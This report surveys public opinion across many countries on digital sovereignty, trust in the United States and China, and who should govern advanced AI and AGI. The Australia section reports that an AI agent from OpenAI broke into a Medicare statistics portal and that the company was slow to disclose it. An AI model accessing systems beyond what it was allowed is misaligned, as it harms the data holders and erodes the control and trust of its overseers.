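In a survey published in April 2026 by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, 99% of Germans surveyed considered greater digital sovereignty important, according to Computer & Automation's *Majority want Technology from Europe*. Silicon Saxony's *Bitkom* (2026) reports that 93% thought Germany depended on other countries for digital technology and 79% wanted it to invest more in key technologies. Because nearly everyone considered sovereignty important, that answer doesn't indicate who would actually change suppliers. The questions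 also covered foreign technology in general, including Chinese phones.

Bitkom's survey of 603 German companies says more about the United States, although it doesn't cover the public. Reuters reported the results in June 2026:

| German companies | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider Germany too dependent on US cloud providers | 78% | 85% |
| Would accept disadvantages for a cloud that processes data only in Germany | 27% | Nearly 40% |
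| Cloud users who feel compelled by US policy to rethink their strategy | 50% | Almost two-thirds |

The last row is unusually direct evidence of distrust of the US government, because it gives the companies' own reason. The speed of the change also suggests distrust. German companies had much the same reasons to support German industry in 2025 as in 2026, so that motive can't easily explain why so many more were rethinking their plans in 2026. However, a cloud that processes data only in Germany could still belong to an American company, so companies that would accept disadvantages to use one wouldn't necessarily give up American suppliers.

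*Digital Sovereignty*, a study by the German economic research institute ZEW, surveyed about 1,100 German companies in September 2025. They reported depending heavily on suppliers outside Europe for software and generative AI, even more than in 2024 and 2021.

French and German respondents to Pew's survey trusted the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trusted their own country, and far more than they trusted the United States. So most of them don't seem to insist on national control, and many might accept an AI system built in another EU country. This is an inference from trust in regulators, and people may be pickier about which countries they buy AI from.

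### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australians have become more suspicious of the United States in particular. The University of Technology Sydney asked 2,045 people in 2025 whether interference in Australia by various foreign countries was a major problem. Its report, *Australians are markedly more worried about the US, still wary about China* (2025), found that 54% were concerned about American interference, up almost 20 points since 2021. Concern about China and Russia had levelled off at around 64%. If Australians had become warier of foreign countries in general, concern about those two should have kept rising too.

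In University of Technology Sydney's next poll, *UTS:ACRI/BIDA Poll 2026* (2026), published on 3 December 2026, Australians now considered the United States about as willing as China to use economic pressure. This is relevant to AI because a government that could cut off another country's access to AGI could put strong economic pressure on it. The university's *What Australians think about China and the US* (2026) adds that 74% considered the American alliance important to Australia's security, but only 41% thought Australia could rely on the United States to support its security interests in the region, and another 41% thought it could not. So at least 33% of Australians considered the alliance important without believing that Australia could rely on the United States.

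In September 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an agent from the American company OpenAI, an AI program that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregate data on health spending, and that Albanese thought OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) describes a political response that focused mostly on global safeguards and the gaps in Australia's own cyber defences, and less on dependence on the United States.

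No published poll appears to have asked Australians about the breach itself. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from the Lowy Institute, which asks whether the potential benefits of AI outweigh the potential risks to society. The share who said the risks were greater rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in March 2026, according to Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reported in mid-November that the share was 65% in a new survey.

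The March survey had 2,013 respondents (Li, 2026, *Poll shows over half of Australians see China ties more important*), so a one-point rise could easily be due to chance. Xinhua did not report when the interviews took place, so some may have preceded the disclosure. The breach could also have hurt opinion of OpenAI or the United States without changing how people weigh the risks of AI as a whole.

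OpenAI already had a poor reputation in Australia. The polling firm Roy Morgan ranked it the 19th least trusted brand in a survey of 17,310 people, according to Information Age's *Australians may love GenAI but we don't trust it*, and it later became the 16th least trusted. Both rankings predate the disclosure. Nash's *10 Million Aussies Use ChatGPT, So Why Is OpenAI's Trust Rating Plummeting?* attributes the distrust to concerns about privacy, ethics, dishonesty, profit and the environment, none of which is about the company being American. Around 10.5 million Australians were still using ChatGPT.

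After the disclosure, in October 2026, the research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australians about personal AI agents. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 26% would consider using one and 51% would not. Half wouldn't let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking with them first. Conjointly had no earlier figure for comparison, so it is unclear whether the breach contributed to this reluctance. People may just not want software spending their money.

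### Southeast Asian professionals

The best-known survey on choosing between the United States and China comes from the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. *The State of Southeast Asia 2026 Survey* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) polled 2,008 people in all 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) between 5 January and 20 February 2026. It doesn't measure public opinion, because the respondents are officials, journalists, businesspeople and experts, according to International Intrigue's *The State of Southeast Asia*.

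The institute asks which rival ASEAN should choose if it "were forced to align itself with one of the strategic rivals", in the wording that Fulcrum's *A harder balance to keep in Southeast Asia* gives. The answers have swung back and forth. The figures for 2023 follow from the 22-point American lead that International Intrigue reports:

| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39% | 61% |
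| 2024 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 2025 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| 2026 | 52.0% | 48.0% |

Asialink's *When US leadership loses its sheen* warns against reading the latest result as a turn towards China. A split of 52 to 48 could be due to chance even in a random sample of this size, and this sample isn't random. The largest shift towards China came between 2023 and 2024, while Joe Biden was president, so dislike of Trump can't be the whole explanation.

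These professionals have nevertheless become very worried about the United States. More than half named American global leadership as their biggest geopolitical concern, ahead of China's behaviour, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026). The survey ended eight days before the war with Iran began, so they weren't reacting to the war. Since 48% still chose the United States, some of them probably did so even though its leadership was their biggest concern, so picking a side under pressure doesn't necessarily mean trusting it.

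The question also has little to do with AI. It doesn't let respondents stay neutral, whereas a ministry in Jakarta can run a Chinese model on American chips. But officials and businesspeople choose AI suppliers, so their opinions may affect which AI their countries use even where most of the public disagrees.

### What people would give up

Many people support domestic production even when a poll question mentions higher prices. The *Allies and partners poll 2026* (2026), which YouGov conducted for the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of Australia, Japan, India and the United States from 13 to 22 May 2026. It found that 67% of Australians wanted to prioritise domestic manufacturing even if consumer goods became more expensive, as did 55% of Indians, 49% of Americans and 48% of Japanese. The question didn't specify how much prices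 would rise, and people might change their minds if the increase were a third.

Americans supported this about as much as the Japanese did, which suggests that many people support domestic industry for reasons unrelated to the United States. AI also differs from most consumer goods. A domestic AI model may cost more and also fail at tasks that the best American model can do, whereas a shirt made in Melbourne may cost more but does the same job as an imported one. A company that has to use the domestic model could lose business to foreign competitors.

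Most German companies were unwilling to accept disadvantages of this kind. If Bitkom put both questions to all 603 companies, at least 45% considered Germany too dependent on American cloud providers but would not accept disadvantages for a Germany-only service (85% minus 40%). Still, the share that would accept them rose by about 12 points in a year, faster than the share that considered Germany too dependent. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Desire for more software from Europe* reports similar reluctance among the German public, who were interested in European products but often saw switching as too much hassle.

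In Canada, local opposition to data centres may be an obstacle to building domestic AI infrastructure. The Angus Reid Institute found that 15% of people would support a large AI data centre within a few blocks of their home, while 68% were opposed. Even if all of that 15% wanted domestic AI infrastructure, at least two-thirds of the people who wanted it would not support having it nearby. They might be happy to have it elsewhere in Canada, since few people want any large industrial building next door. But Canadians who live far from data centres would also pay more if electricity prices went up. Leger (2026), a Canadian pollster, found that 81% were concerned about data centres raising household electricity bills.

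Subscribers to The Logic were the exception, with nearly 80% still backing sovereignty when the question mentioned American retaliation. They may be unusually committed. A trade threat that might never be carried out is also easier to accept than a worse product every day. Public First found that most people who distrust American models use them anyway, which suggests that many would put up with dependence if the alternative were clearly worse.

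The difference in quality between American products and the alternatives could be much larger for AGI than it is for today's cloud services. If only American companies had AGI, people who wanted independence would have to do without it for a while, and no pollster seems to have asked whether they would be willing to.

### Fear of China

Opinion of the United States has held up better in Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland than in Canada, Germany, France and Australia. All eight are American allies, so having an alliance doesn't explain the difference. Many people in the first four see a nearby country as a threat, so they may feel more need for American protection. Fear of China is only part of the pattern, because the threat is Russia for Poland, and North Korea as well as China for South Korea.

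The United States Studies Centre's poll covers three countries in more detail. Jiji Press' *Fewer Japanese than Australians, Indians Feel U.S. Harmful to Asia* (2026) reports the figures in the third row.

| | Japan | India | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is a danger | 66% | 59% | 47% |
| China is an economic partner | 28% | 43% | 64% |
| The US is mostly harmful to Asia | 12% | 37% | 36% |
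| Trump's second term has been good for their country | 8% | 15% | 16% |
| Their country needs the US more than ever | 36% | 44% | 49% |

Japan and Australia fit the idea that fear of China makes people more tolerant of American power. The Japanese were more likely than Australians to see China as a danger and a third as likely to call the United States harmful, even though they thought no better of Trump's second term. India doesn't fit, because most Indians saw China as a danger yet called the United States harmful about as often as Australians did. India has no defence treaty with the United States, so Indians may be less inclined to see American power as protection.

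The last row also fits the theory poorly, because the Japanese were the least likely to say they needed the United States more than ever. Japanese respondents often avoid taking a side, which may lower their figures for both harm and need. When asked in the same poll to choose between regulating AI and encouraging innovation, 41% of them chose neither.

Differences between younger and older Australians support the theory more clearly. Among those under 35, 37% saw China as mostly helpful in Asia and 37% said Australia needed the American alliance more than ever. Among those over 65, the figures were 16% and 63%. Both groups were living under the same governments and judging the same American president. But they differ in many other ways, including what they remember of the Cold War, so fear of China may not explain their different views of the alliance.

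Thailand and the Philippines are both American treaty allies, but only the Philippines has a territorial dispute with China. *Southeast Asian economies lean toward Beijing* (Yang, 2026) reports that Thailand was among the countries where ISEAS respondents most strongly favoured China, while Filipinos clearly preferred the United States in Pew's survey. ISEAS surveyed professionals and Pew surveyed the public, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with people valuing the United States mainly for protection.

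People who are afraid of China may see American technology as a way to become more independent. In each of the four countries that the United States Studies Centre polled, between 53% and 61% of people wanted closer economic links with the other three to reduce dependence on China. Only 9% of Japanese and 20% of Australians preferred to keep current economic policies towards China for the sake of lower prices. The poll had no question about AI, but someone in Tokyo who wants to avoid Chinese AI might well choose an American model, then switch to a Japanese one as soon as it was good enough.

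## Whom would people rather have govern advanced AI?

Most people say they want international rules for AI, but when they have to choose between international and national rules, they favour international ones only slightly. Chinese people prefer national rules, and Americans have no clear preference. Many people also trust their own government more than a foreign one. These attitudes are compatible, because a country can help write international rules and still refuse to follow rules written in Washington or Beijing. Most of the evidence concerns today's AI, and little of it covers compromises such as an American project in which allies can vote.

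### What people could choose

The options a survey offers can change whether people appear to favor innovation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a survey by Google and the pollster Ipsos in which 58% of people thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41% preferred to protect industries through regulation. But in an experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people chose between regulation to strengthen technological innovation and regulation to strengthen people's safety, and they chose safety about 61% of the time. Medical advances probably appeal to people more than innovation in the abstract, and safety probably appeals to them more than protecting industries.

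Surveys about who should govern AI differ just as much. The largest, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) compared the two leading AI powers. Ipsos asked people in 30 countries only about their own government.

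| Survey | Options | Form of the question |
|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | International law, government, industry, government and industry together, an independent regulator | Agree or disagree with each |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | National or international rules, written by governments or technology firms | Choose one of two proposals |
| Li | Actors including the US and Chinese governments, the EU, technology firms and research institutes | Trust in each |
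| Poushter and colleagues | Own country, the EU, the United States, China | Trust in each |
| Ipsos | Own government | Trust or not |

These surveys can't show how many people would prefer an international body to American leadership, because none made people choose between the United States, their own government and an international body. Two offered the United States as an option but let people trust several actors at once, and two others offered international rules but not the United States.

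### Support for international rules

The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked people who should regulate AI, and let them agree with as many answers as they liked:

| Who should regulate AI | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 9% |
| Industry, government and existing regulators together | 71% | 12% |
| The government, existing regulators or both | 69% | 14% |
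| Industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 15% |

International law was the most popular option in most of the 47 countries, and at least 60% of people agreed with it in every country, including the United States and China. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) concludes that people expect national and international regulation involving both government and industry.

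The five figures add up to 345%, so the average respondent agreed with about three and a half of the five options. Respondents could support international law, national regulation and self-regulation by companies without saying which should prevail if they conflicted. Support for international law was only seven points higher than for national government, and almost two-thirds supported even self-regulation by industry.

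Questions like this can also overstate support. Many people agree with statements that sound reasonable, especially on subjects they know little about. In this survey, 83% of respondents weren't aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic, only 5% were aware of one, although the EU had already adopted an AI law that covers the country.

People can support international law without wanting a world authority. International law can be a treaty that their own government negotiates, signs and may later leave. A Brazilian could support such a treaty because it would give Brazil a say over American companies, but still object to an international body that could overrule Brazil.

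### When people have to choose

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States in December 2025, using online panels. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied three features of the proposals:

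- whether the aim was safety or innovation
- whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules
- whether each country would set its own rules or many countries would agree on them.

Researchers call this a conjoint experiment. Someone might have to choose, for example, between international rules written by technology firms to protect people's safety and national rules written by governments to promote innovation. Because the features vary at random, the researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

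People were 2.9 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it was international, and 12.5 points more likely if it aimed at safety. These averages include pairs in which both proposals were international or both were national, about 43% of the total, where that feature couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57%, people chose the international proposal about 53% of the time:

50 + 2.9 / (2 × 0.57) ≈ 52.5

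The same calculation gives these results for each country:

| Country | Chose international over national | Chose governments over firms | Chose safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 56% | 47% | 62% |
| India | 55% | 51% | 53% |
| Brazil | 54% | 48% | 58% |
| Germany | 54% | 55% | 68% |
| United Kingdom | 53% | 55% | 69% |
| United States | 50% | 52% | 65% |
| China | 46% | 59% | 51% |

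Five of these results are too close to 50% to rule out chance: the American result for international rules, the Indian and South African results for governments, and the Indian and Chinese results for safety.

Even where people favoured international rules, the preference was weak. People chose the first proposal 56% of the time, so a proposal's position affected their choices more than whether its rules were national or international. This didn't bias the other results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions.

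People also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. On average, international proposals scored only 0.06 points higher than national ones, and both scored above the midpoint of the scale. Many people would therefore probably accept either kind of rules, even if they preferred one.

People preferred international rules most strongly for warfare, choosing them about 54% of the time, compared with 52% for the workplace and 51% for policing. This makes sense, since one country's weapons threaten other countries more directly than its workplace software does. AGI could have large military uses, so people might favour international rules more strongly for it than for today's AI. But people in China clearly preferred national rules for military AI, and Americans again had no significant preference.

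Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Americans and Chinese people are less willing to accept international rules because their countries are ahead in AI. Such rules would limit American and Chinese companies most, while South Africans might gain some influence over technology that other countries control. But people in the UK, Germany and India favoured international rules even though their countries also rank among the top ten in AI. Support for these rules may therefore depend more on whether a country is far ahead of nearly all others than on whether it is good at AI.

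### The cost to one's own country

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. Those who disagreed showed essentially no preference for international AI rules, so the overall preference comes largely from people who accept some loss of sovereignty in principle.

It is unclear how much they would accept in practice, because the proposals in the experiment did not say what countries would have to give up. An Indian might favour international rules on military AI but oppose them if they stopped India from building a weapon that Pakistan already had. To test this, researchers could add a fourth feature to the proposals, such as whether foreign inspectors could visit the country's laboratories or whether other countries could outvote its government.

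Support for international rules is also different from trust in the United Nations. People with more confidence in the UN favoured international rules only slightly more than people with less. If most people had imagined the UN making the rules, the difference would probably have been larger.

People seem to care more about what the rules do than about who makes them. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that people would choose innovation-focused national rules written by technology firms about 41% of the time against a random alternative. The researchers consider this package close to the current American approach. People would choose the opposite package, safety-focused international rules written by governments, about 59% of the time. The focus on safety accounts for about 12.5 points of this 18-point gap, while having governments write the rules and making the rules international account for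 only about 3 points each.

An American government that put safety first might therefore improve its standing abroad more than one that gave other countries a say without changing its priorities. But the national option in this experiment meant that each country would set its own rules, not that Americans would set rules for Germans, which would probably be much less popular in Germany.

### Trust in one's own government

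In parallel surveys, Li asked Americans and Chinese people how much they trusted various actors to lead global AI governance. Both groups trusted their own government most and the other country's least. The EU, technology firms, research institutes and other actors came in between.

If either the United States or China governed AI for the whole world, people in the other country would live under the actor they trust least. On average, American and Chinese respondents both trusted the EU more than they trusted each other's country. A third party might therefore be easier for both to accept than the rival, even though it would be neither's first choice.

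Li predicted this result in a May 2025 talk, *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025). Li argued that people trust their own country more than others, and that they distrust a rival most if they see it as untrustworthy or hostile. Pew's finding that most of the foreign publics it surveyed trusted their own country most to regulate AI fits the first claim. For Canada, the argument suggests that, if the same is true there, Canadians would trust their own country most and would find American leadership harder to accept if they came to see the United States as a hostile rival.

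Li's evidence comes only from the two countries most likely to lead, so this extension goes beyond it. Kenya's government is not a realistic candidate to govern AGI, so Kenyans would have to choose among outsiders. Some people in China may also be reluctant to criticise their government in a survey, which would raise its score.

People may trust their own government more than any other actor and still not trust it much. Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the 30 countries surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore and an average of 54%. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI. Li's surveys date from May 2025 or earlier, so the US government's lead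 over other actors may have shrunk since then.

Trust in one's own country may also depend on whether the question mentions the government. In Pew's survey, 64% of Canadians and 70% of Germans trusted their own country to regulate AI. When Ipsos asked about their government at around the same time, the figures were 40% and 49%.

The gap varies by country, though. Of the 21 countries in both surveys, Ipsos found lower trust than Pew in 14, higher trust in six and the same trust in Spain. In Argentina, the Ipsos figure was 61% and Pew's was 33%. Differences in sampling could explain much of this, because Ipsos probably reached more people who are comfortable with technology. The preference for one's own country is common in Pew's data, but its strength depends a good deal on how the pollster asks.

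Li also found that people who considered AI beneficial and supported international cooperation trusted a wide range of actors more, including the rival. Li suggests that stressing shared benefits might narrow the trust gap. The surveys don't test this, and such people may be more trusting in general. An experiment could test it by showing some respondents a message about shared benefits and checking whether their trust in the rival rose more than their trust in other actors.

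### Scientists, companies and AI itself

People have more confidence in scientists than in governments to build AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked people how much confidence they had in organisations in their country to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. Between 78% and 88% had at least moderate confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations.

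| At least moderate confidence | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies | 64% | 84% |
| Other commercial organisations | 60% | 75% |
| National government | 58% | 65% |

In Li's surveys, by contrast, both Americans and Chinese people trusted their own government more than research institutes. The results may differ because building AI and governing it are different tasks. Someone could want scientists to build an AI system that reads X-rays and still want an elected government to decide who may use it. So confidence in scientists is weak evidence that people want them to govern AI.

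In emerging economies, people were 19 points more likely to have confidence in big technology companies than in their government. Lundgren and Tallberg found a similar pattern, especially in India and South Africa. Brazilians slightly preferred to have technology firms, rather than governments, write AI rules. Of the six technology companies that the University of Melbourne and KPMG name as examples, four are American: Apple, Meta, Google and OpenAI. In some countries, an AGI project might therefore be more welcome if it seemed to belong to an American company rather than the American government.

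But this evidence has limits. The online sample in Nigeria, for example, was unusually urban and well educated, according to Stanford HAI. People can also be confident that a company will develop AI responsibly without wanting it to regulate itself. In the seven-country experiment, even people with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred governments to write the rules. People who knew more about AI also preferred governments, by a wider margin than those who knew less.

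Companies could also lose support as the stakes rise. People had no clear preference between governments and companies for governing AI in the workplace, but they preferred governments for AI in policing and warfare. AGI could affect all three areas, so people who are happy for a company to write the rules for workplace AI may not want it to govern AGI.

Some people would consider letting AI decide. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public input into AI, runs a series of surveys and discussions called the Global Dialogues. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that the first seven rounds involved more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In the ninth round, 36.6% of 1,103 people agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, according to the nonprofit. Agnew, its research director, also reports that people trusted AI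 chatbots more than companies or community leaders.

Some of those 36.6% may be expressing frustration with politicians more than a wish to be governed by AI. The question also doesn't specify who would control the AI. If it ran on American servers under American law, people who preferred it to their own representatives might end up under American control without having chosen it. The survey averaged only 16 people from each of the 69 countries, too few to show where the idea is most popular.

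### Limits on superintelligent AI

Many people would rather slow the development of powerful AI than choose someone to lead it. In September 2026, Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* ("Most people in six countries saw AI as a threat to humanity") reported on a Politico poll in Canada, France, Germany, Spain, the UK and the United States. In each country, 45% to 51% of people thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks, while 31% to 40% supported building more powerful models for their benefits.

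The six countries are all wealthy and Western, so the poll doesn't represent world opinion. It also measures what people want to happen but not whom they would trust to bring it about. A German who wants AI to slow down might support a treaty, American self-restraint or a European ban on powerful models, each of which would give power to a different authority.

Some countries would also lose more than others by slowing down. Americans would give up part of their lead, while Spaniards would mainly be asking other people to stop. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) ("Poll: most Americans consider the risk of AI destroying humanity real"), from the Russian state news agency, reports a Public First poll for Politico that asked Americans about this tradeoff. In the poll, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that was necessary to make AI safer, while 37%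 would accept risks to keep its lead. The remaining 20% chose neither.

More Americans would give up the lead than take risks to keep it, but neither group is a majority. Even Trump's voters were fairly evenly split, according to Vesti.az, with 44% wanting AI to slow down and 40% not wanting the United States to fall behind even if that meant extra risk. Support for slowing down might be higher if other countries had to slow down too, because the United States could then do so without falling behind.

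Other American polls from autumn 2026 also show support for restraint:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.
- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

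Many people outside the United States would probably welcome these limits, but American voters who support them may not want to share control. They could want strict safety standards and still insist that only Americans enforce them.

Experts expect something different from what most people say they want. In a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 experts, more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented. The experts considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules, although this would leave out most of the world. Such an agreement would be international in a narrow sense. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, by contrast, international governance meant that many countries agree on the rules. South Africans, who favoured international rules most, might object to a deal between two governments as much as to control by one.

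### A US-led project with limits

None of the surveys above offered the option of a US-led AGI project in which allies had votes, or one that the United States ran alone but let foreign inspectors check. Respondents who rejected American control might accept one of these compromises, but the existing results can't show how many.

The closest evidence on outside inspection is about ordinary AI systems. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked people what would make them more willing to trust an organisation's AI, and 74% agreed that assurance by an independent third party would, the lowest share for any of the eight measures in the survey. The figures were 83% for adherence to international standards and 84% for the ability of humans to override the system. Inspection may be less appealing because people don't know who the inspectors would be or whether they could act on what they found.

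People were also comfortable with mixed arrangements when given the option. Joint regulation by industry, government and existing regulators had 71% support, slightly more than regulation by government and existing regulators alone. But sharing control between a government and companies in one country is much easier than sharing it between countries with different interests, so this is weak evidence about support for a project in which allied countries have votes.

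A new conjoint experiment could test the compromises directly. It could randomly give each proposal for governing AGI one of five arrangements:

1. The United States decides alone.
2. The United States decides, and outside inspectors check its work.
3. The United States leads, and allies have votes.
4. Many countries decide together.
5. Each country decides for itself.

Samples the size of Lundgren and Tallberg's would be large enough to detect fairly small differences. In Germany, where they surveyed 2,010 people, the standard error for international rules was about 0.7 points. With five arrangements instead of two, each would appear less often, and the standard error would rise by a factor of about √(5/2), to roughly 1.1 points. That would be precise enough to detect differences of a little over two points. In India, where weighting made the results less precise, differences would have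 to be more than four points to be detected.

Suppose Germans were 20 percentage points less likely to choose American control than decision-making by many countries. If giving allies votes removed most of that gap, Germans' main objection would be that they had no say. If votes made little difference but inspections narrowed the gap, they would be more worried about what the United States might do in secret. If neither helped, they would probably be objecting to the United States itself, and a better-designed American project would do little to win them over.

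## Would foreign publics see a US-controlled AGI as legitimate?

No published survey outside the United States appears to have asked which country should control AGI, so nobody knows whether foreign publics would see American control as legitimate. Answers to related questions suggest that most people have no settled view yet, and that many would accept American control only on conditions, such as a say for their own country. They also suggest that most people in France, Canada and Australia, where opinion of the United States is very low, would probably object if Washington decided alone.

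### What pollsters have asked about AGI

Outside the United States, pollsters have mostly asked whether anyone should build very powerful AI, and how fast. Even those questions are rare. In August 2025, Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, listed 161 questions from 37 countries about people's general feelings towards AI, but only three about how likely AGI or superintelligence is, all from one country.

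The closest evidence is a 2024 Public First poll of UK adults, reported by the Center for Data Innovation (2024). In the poll, 51% said that trying to create a superintelligence (an AI much more intelligent than any human) was a bad idea, and 21% said it was a good one.

Public First also asked Britons to choose between two AI policies. The poll found that 39% preferred developing AI rapidly so that the UK has the world's most powerful systems, while 43% preferred developing it responsibly, even if countries like China took the lead. Another 18% didn't know. The question is close to one about who should lead, but it mentions only the UK and China. Some Britons who chose the second policy might be content for the United States to lead, while others might strongly object.

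In the same poll, 68% wanted an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety and security, a much smaller role than controlling AGI. The poll also found that 65% wanted to ban exports of advanced AI to hostile governments, so most Britons accepted that a country with advanced AI may decide who else gets it, at least when that country is their own.

Later polls are about the pace of AI development. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, reports in *2025 Poll Results* (2025) that 73% of Britons polled by YouGov favoured halting the rapid development of superintelligence. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports that 60% in a YouGov poll wanted to ban the development of smarter-than-human AI. In France, only 8% want to speed AI up, according to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*. People who want a ban would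 presumably object to any superintelligence, whether it was American, British or French.

Experts have considered control of AGI in more detail. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2026) describes a survey of 335 people in 65 countries that used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's answers and can revise their own. It outlined 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five models of supranational governance. Polls could usefully ask the public about these options, but the panel isn't a sample of any country's population.

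### From trust to acceptance

Suppose a Brazilian tells Pew that she has some trust in the United States to regulate AI. That answer alone wouldn't show that she would accept a US-controlled AGI as legitimate. She would also need to have a real opinion about American regulation of today's AI, keep trusting the United States when it had far more power, believe that it had the right to decide for Brazil, and want Brazil to comply even with a decision she disliked.

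In every country Pew surveyed, people who liked the United States were more likely to trust it on AI, and the same political side, left or right, was usually more trusting across countries, so the answers probably weren't random. But if people are mainly expressing their opinion of the United States, their trust might not last through a new president or a trade war.

Someone who trusts a country with some power might still not trust it with far more. But some evidence suggests that attitudes to AI extend to dangerous uses of it. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which varied in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. People who saw AI as beneficial were substantially more supportive of these uses. If the Brazilian likes AI, she might therefore be less alarmed by AGI than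 its power would suggest.

Other evidence suggests that trust would shrink. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 55% of people trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Trust might be lower still for the government with authority over those companies. People may also find the idea of very powerful AI frightening. In the 2024 British poll, 70% thought a superintelligent AI would be used to create new weapons, while around 27% thought it was likely to radically accelerate economic growth.

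Even if foreign publics trusted the United States completely, they might not think it had the right to make decisions for them. A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, even when the patient is sure the surgeon is excellent. Political scientists often use confidence in an international organisation to measure its perceived legitimacy, assuming that people who have confidence in it usually accept its authority. That is reasonable for the United Nations, which Brazil chose to join and where it has a vote. Brazil has no such membership or vote in the United States, so a Brazilian could have full confidence in American regulators and still think Brazil has no duty to follow their decisions.

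The last question is whether people who see an authority as legitimate are more likely to comply with it. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), a study of Chicago residents, found that people who saw the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law. Lundgren and Tallberg also argue that citizens are more likely to comply with rules that match what they want, though their experiment didn't test this. Neither work covers obedience to a foreign government.

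A question about technology companies comes closer. English, Posthofen and colleagues, writing for YouGov, report on a 2025 survey that asked people in nine countries whether their authorities should enforce Big Tech regulations even at the risk of annoying President Trump, or go easier to improve relations with him.

| Country | Enforce the rules | Go easier |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 75% | 9% |
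| Australia | 74% | 11% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 10% |
| Canada | 66% | 15% |
| Spain | 65% | 18% |
| Germany | 64% | 11% |
| France | 53% | 17% |
| Italy | 53% | 15% |
| Romania | 43% | 29% |

Few people in these countries wanted to defer to an American president on technology. English and colleagues point out that Trump's unpopularity probably explains a significant part of the result, and that a question about "the United States" might have produced more deference. The survey question also mentioned no penalty for refusing beyond annoying the president. More people would want to comply if their country could lose access to AGI by refusing, but they could want this out of fear, without believing that Washington has the right to decide.

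### Trust isn't consent, and distrust isn't rejection

The British results show that people can trust the United States without wanting to defer to it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 37% of people in the UK trusted it to regulate AI, while YouGov found 75% in favour of enforcement. These shares add up to 112%, so if both applied at the same time, at least 12% of Britons held both views, or about a third of those who trusted the United States. This minimum is rough because the surveys had different samples and took place months apart.

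Distrusting the United States doesn't necessarily mean rejecting its control of AGI either. A Greek who distrusts the United States may distrust the Greek government more. A Dutch person may expect the United States to act selfishly but still prefer American rules for AGI to no rules at all. Others may dislike US control but think that someone has to decide and that whoever builds AGI is the obvious candidate.

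To see how much this matters, suppose that a share *t* of a country's people trust the United States on AI, that *a* of them would accept American control of AGI, and that *b* of everyone else would. Total acceptance is then:

acceptance = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*

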